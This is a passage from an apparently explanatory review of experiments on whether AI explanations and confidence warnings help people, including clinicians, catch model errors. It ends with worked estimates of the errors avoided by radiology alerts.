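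Showing people explanations as well as the AI's confidence did not measurably improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%. In the other two tasks, the AI's help also improved accuracy, and adding explanations brought no significant further gain.

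The averages don't show that explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so in general they made people more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was correct. The exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong, compared with showing only its confidence. This may be because most people could see those errors without help and became wary of the AI.

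The researchers also tried a display that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well as the AI's own when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed less often with the uncertain outputs, as a warning should make them do. But doubting the AI helps people only if they can then find the right answer, and participants' final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

This experiment provides limited evidence about safety signals, for two reasons. The AI was wrong on eight of the 50 reviews in each set, but its confidence was above the 89% cut-off for only one of the eight, so the evidence on confident errors in these tasks comes from one beer review and one book review. In the logic task, the researchers adapted the explanations from a test-preparation book and wrote a plausible argument for every wrong option. Because these explanations didn't come from the model, they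 could persuade people but couldn't reveal faults in its reasoning, and revealing such faults is the main reason to add a feature attribution to a warning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two signals separately. In their first experiment, 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and some of them saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". People who saw it followed the model more often when its confidence was high, while those who didn't followed the model at about the same rate regardless of its confidence. But seeing the confidence didn't improve accuracy. Participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so their own answers were no better than the doubtful outputs they rejected.

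A second experiment showed participants a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the model's confidence. They switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever the model's confidence, as participants did without any extra information. But only nine people saw the chart, and the two comparison groups also had nine each, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

It was also a weak test for confident errors. Each participant saw eight cases in which the model's confidence was between 90% and 100%. If the model was as well calibrated as the researchers report, the average participant would have seen fewer than one error among those eight.

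### Tests with clinicians

The clearest warning about explanations comes from a randomised study of hospital clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Of these, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

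Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% when clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

The clinicians did not recover from the biased model's wrong advice, even though the explanations pointed to the visible shortcut it used, which should have made this a favourable case for an explanation. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the training to know that bone density doesn't show whether a patient has pneumonia.

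The result, from professionals judging individual cases, strengthens the concern raised by the dog-breed experiment, in which heatmaps didn't lead people to reject faulty classifiers. The study randomised explanations but not uncertainty, so it leaves open whether a low-confidence warning would have made clinicians look at the explanation more critically. When a shortcut causes an error, though, the model's confidence would often be high.

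Neurosurgeons gained little from saliency maps even when the AI's advice was generally helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three steps. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad saliency map was added. The last gain was not statistically significant. Because the surgeons always saw the map last, even this small gain could have come from looking at the scans again.

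The same review rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it rated most rigorous compared three types of explanation among 118 non-expert participants. Explanations showing how an image would have to differ for the AI's output to change did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, none of which measures whether people make better decisions.

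Medical students are closer to the intended users than online workers. *The Effect of Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification on Medical Students' Perspectives* (Toh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a cancer-screening case to study 131 students in Singapore and China. The students found the AI more usable with explanations and uncertainty estimates, and they wanted clinically relevant explanations and uncertainty put in context. These findings are useful to designers, but they concern the students' perceptions, so they don't show that the students would catch more of the model's errors.

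*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* includes a test that more trials could copy. In ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose on their own, then after seeing the AI's dose, and finally after seeing the AI's dose with a deliberately faulty explanation. The researchers made these explanations by shuffling which contribution was assigned to which feature, and experts removed any that might have been plausible. Nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

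If clinicians accept a dose as readily with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, the content of the explanation isn't affecting their judgment. An equivalent test for heatmaps would show radiologists a map from another patient's image. A trial comparing real maps, swapped maps and no map could separate the effect of the information in a map from the reassurance of seeing one.

### Why the results differ

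Showing uncertainty can improve a decision only if the person has an alternative to the model's answer. This probably explains much of the difference between two experiments that used the same census data. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, and confidence scores didn't raise accuracy. *Why not both?* used cases selected because people were sure and the model was not, or the reverse. The clearest gains came when the participant was unsure and the model was confident.

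A gain like that comes from following the model, though. When participants were confident and the model was not, its help made almost no difference to accuracy. The experiment therefore mainly supports using confidence scores to help people accept good advice, and provides less evidence about using them as a warning.

Knowing something the model doesn't helps people only if it bears on the cases the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues told some participants that their model had no data on marital status, which had been the most important feature. This made little difference to the results. The model was right 83% of the time without marital status and 84% with it, so participants who knew it had little to correct. A radiologist who knows that a chest drain came out that morning may have a much larger advantage on a few images and none on the rest.

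The model's error rate also affects the results. Explanations that make people more likely to accept any output, right or wrong, will look helpful in a study with a very accurate model and harmful in one with a biased model. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians did better with the more accurate model and worse with the biased one, and explanations accompanied both.

The study of biased models is evidence against relying on experts to spot a bad explanation better than lay people do, even though experts know which features should matter. Expertise may still help when clinicians have time, know about the shortcut, or read an explanation in words instead of a highlighted region, but these experiments don't establish that it helps in any of those cases.

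None of these differences clearly explains why the combination succeeded in the credit-score experiment, which also used online workers and a familiar kind of SHAP chart. That experiment had more possible answers than the salary tasks, so once a low certainty score made people doubt the first answer, an explanation may have helped them choose among the rest. This is a guess, and the result could also be a chance finding that would not recur in a larger experiment.

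### Guidance and accurate warnings

A person who sees a low confidence score may not know what to do about it. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (*'The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?'*, 2025) tested whether teaching people about the strengths of humans and of the AI would help. In their pre-registered experiment, uncertainty displays alone did not improve the team's performance or people's understanding of the AI, compared with recommendations alone.

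Adding the guidance to the uncertainty display significantly increased correct self-reliance, where people rightly kept to their own judgment. It also somewhat improved overall performance. People's numeracy or familiarity with the format seemed to matter less than how difficult and uncertain the case was. The guidance might work just as well without the uncertainty display, so this result is better evidence for training than for the combination.

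With such guidance, the radiologist could learn that the model was trained on few children's images, tends to mistake old scars for pneumonia, and has no information about the patient's history. The radiologist would then have a reason to trust their own reading when a warning appears on a child's image. Practice with feedback is another form of training. Participants in the salary experiments saw the true answers during practice rounds, so they could learn where the model went wrong. Radiologists often learn the true diagnosis weeks later or never, so a hospital would have to prepare a set of practice cases that includes the true diagnoses.

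People also need warnings to appear on the right outputs. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, a study with 210 participants. An AI had followed puzzle instructions such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left", sometimes choosing the wrong piece. Participants read the AI's messages and judged whether it had chosen correctly.

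Participants who saw the AI's ordinary messages but not the board accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from correct ones. Another group read a precise description of the chosen piece, with an expression of doubt added when the move was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the correct ones. Combining a statement of what the AI had done with a statement of doubt thus had the effect a safety signal should have.

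But the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed the doubts. When they placed doubts according to the AI's uncertainty instead, the benefit disappeared, and the doubts could do more harm than good. That uncertainty score had an area under the curve of only about 0.55 for detecting errors, barely better than guessing. The chest radiograph classifiers' confidence detected errors better, but still far from perfectly. The participants also judged recorded moves with nothing at stake, and a description of a puzzle piece is much easier to check than a heatmap.

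An experiment that puts warnings on all the wrong outputs and no others shows how much an ideal detector could improve people's decisions. A second experiment has to use the real detector, because its false alerts and missed errors change how people respond to all the warnings.

### From alerts to errors avoided

The earlier example had 10,000 outputs, of which 500 were wrong. Alerting on either signal flagged 380 of the errors and 926 correct outputs. Suppose radiologists correct 60% of the flagged errors and wrongly overturn 5% of the flagged correct outputs. These percentages and all the response rates below are assumptions.

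The alerts then prevent 228 errors and add about 46, a net reduction of about 182 errors. The table repeats the calculation for a model that is wrong on only 1% of outputs, with the same detector and radiologists.

| | 5% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors | 380 | 76 |
| Errors corrected (60%, assumed) | 228 | 45.6 |
| Flagged correct outputs | 926 | 965 |
| Correct outputs overturned (5%, assumed) | 46.3 | 48.3 |
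| Net errors avoided | 181.7 | −2.7 |

With the more accurate model, the alerts cause slightly more errors than they prevent. A hospital could still want them if a missed pneumonia does much more harm than a wrongly rejected output.

Suppose a heatmap makes radiologists more willing to accept the model's answer, as explanations did in several of the experiments, so that they correct only 50% of the flagged errors but overturn only 3% of the flagged correct outputs. At a 5% error rate, the net gain falls from 182 to about 162. At a 1% error rate, the small loss becomes a gain of about nine. Because the same heatmap harms decisions in one hospital and improves them in the other, a trial should measure how often radiologists accept flagged errors and how often they accept flagged correct outputs, not just the net result.

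These figures assume that radiologists would otherwise accept every output, but they would catch some errors without alerts, and alerts may make them less careful with unflagged outputs. Suppose that without alerts they correct 30% of errors and overturn 1% of correct outputs. With alerts, they respond to flagged outputs as in the first example, but for unflagged outputs both rates halve, to 15% and 0.5%.

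| 10,000 outputs, 500 wrong | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 150 | 246 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 95 | 89 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 445 | 343 |

The alerts now prevent 102 errors instead of 182. A hospital that tracked only the flagged outputs would miss this difference, so the trial needs a group that gets the model's advice without alerts. If each of the 1,306 alerts takes two extra minutes, they add about 44 hours of work, or roughly 26 minutes for each error prevented.
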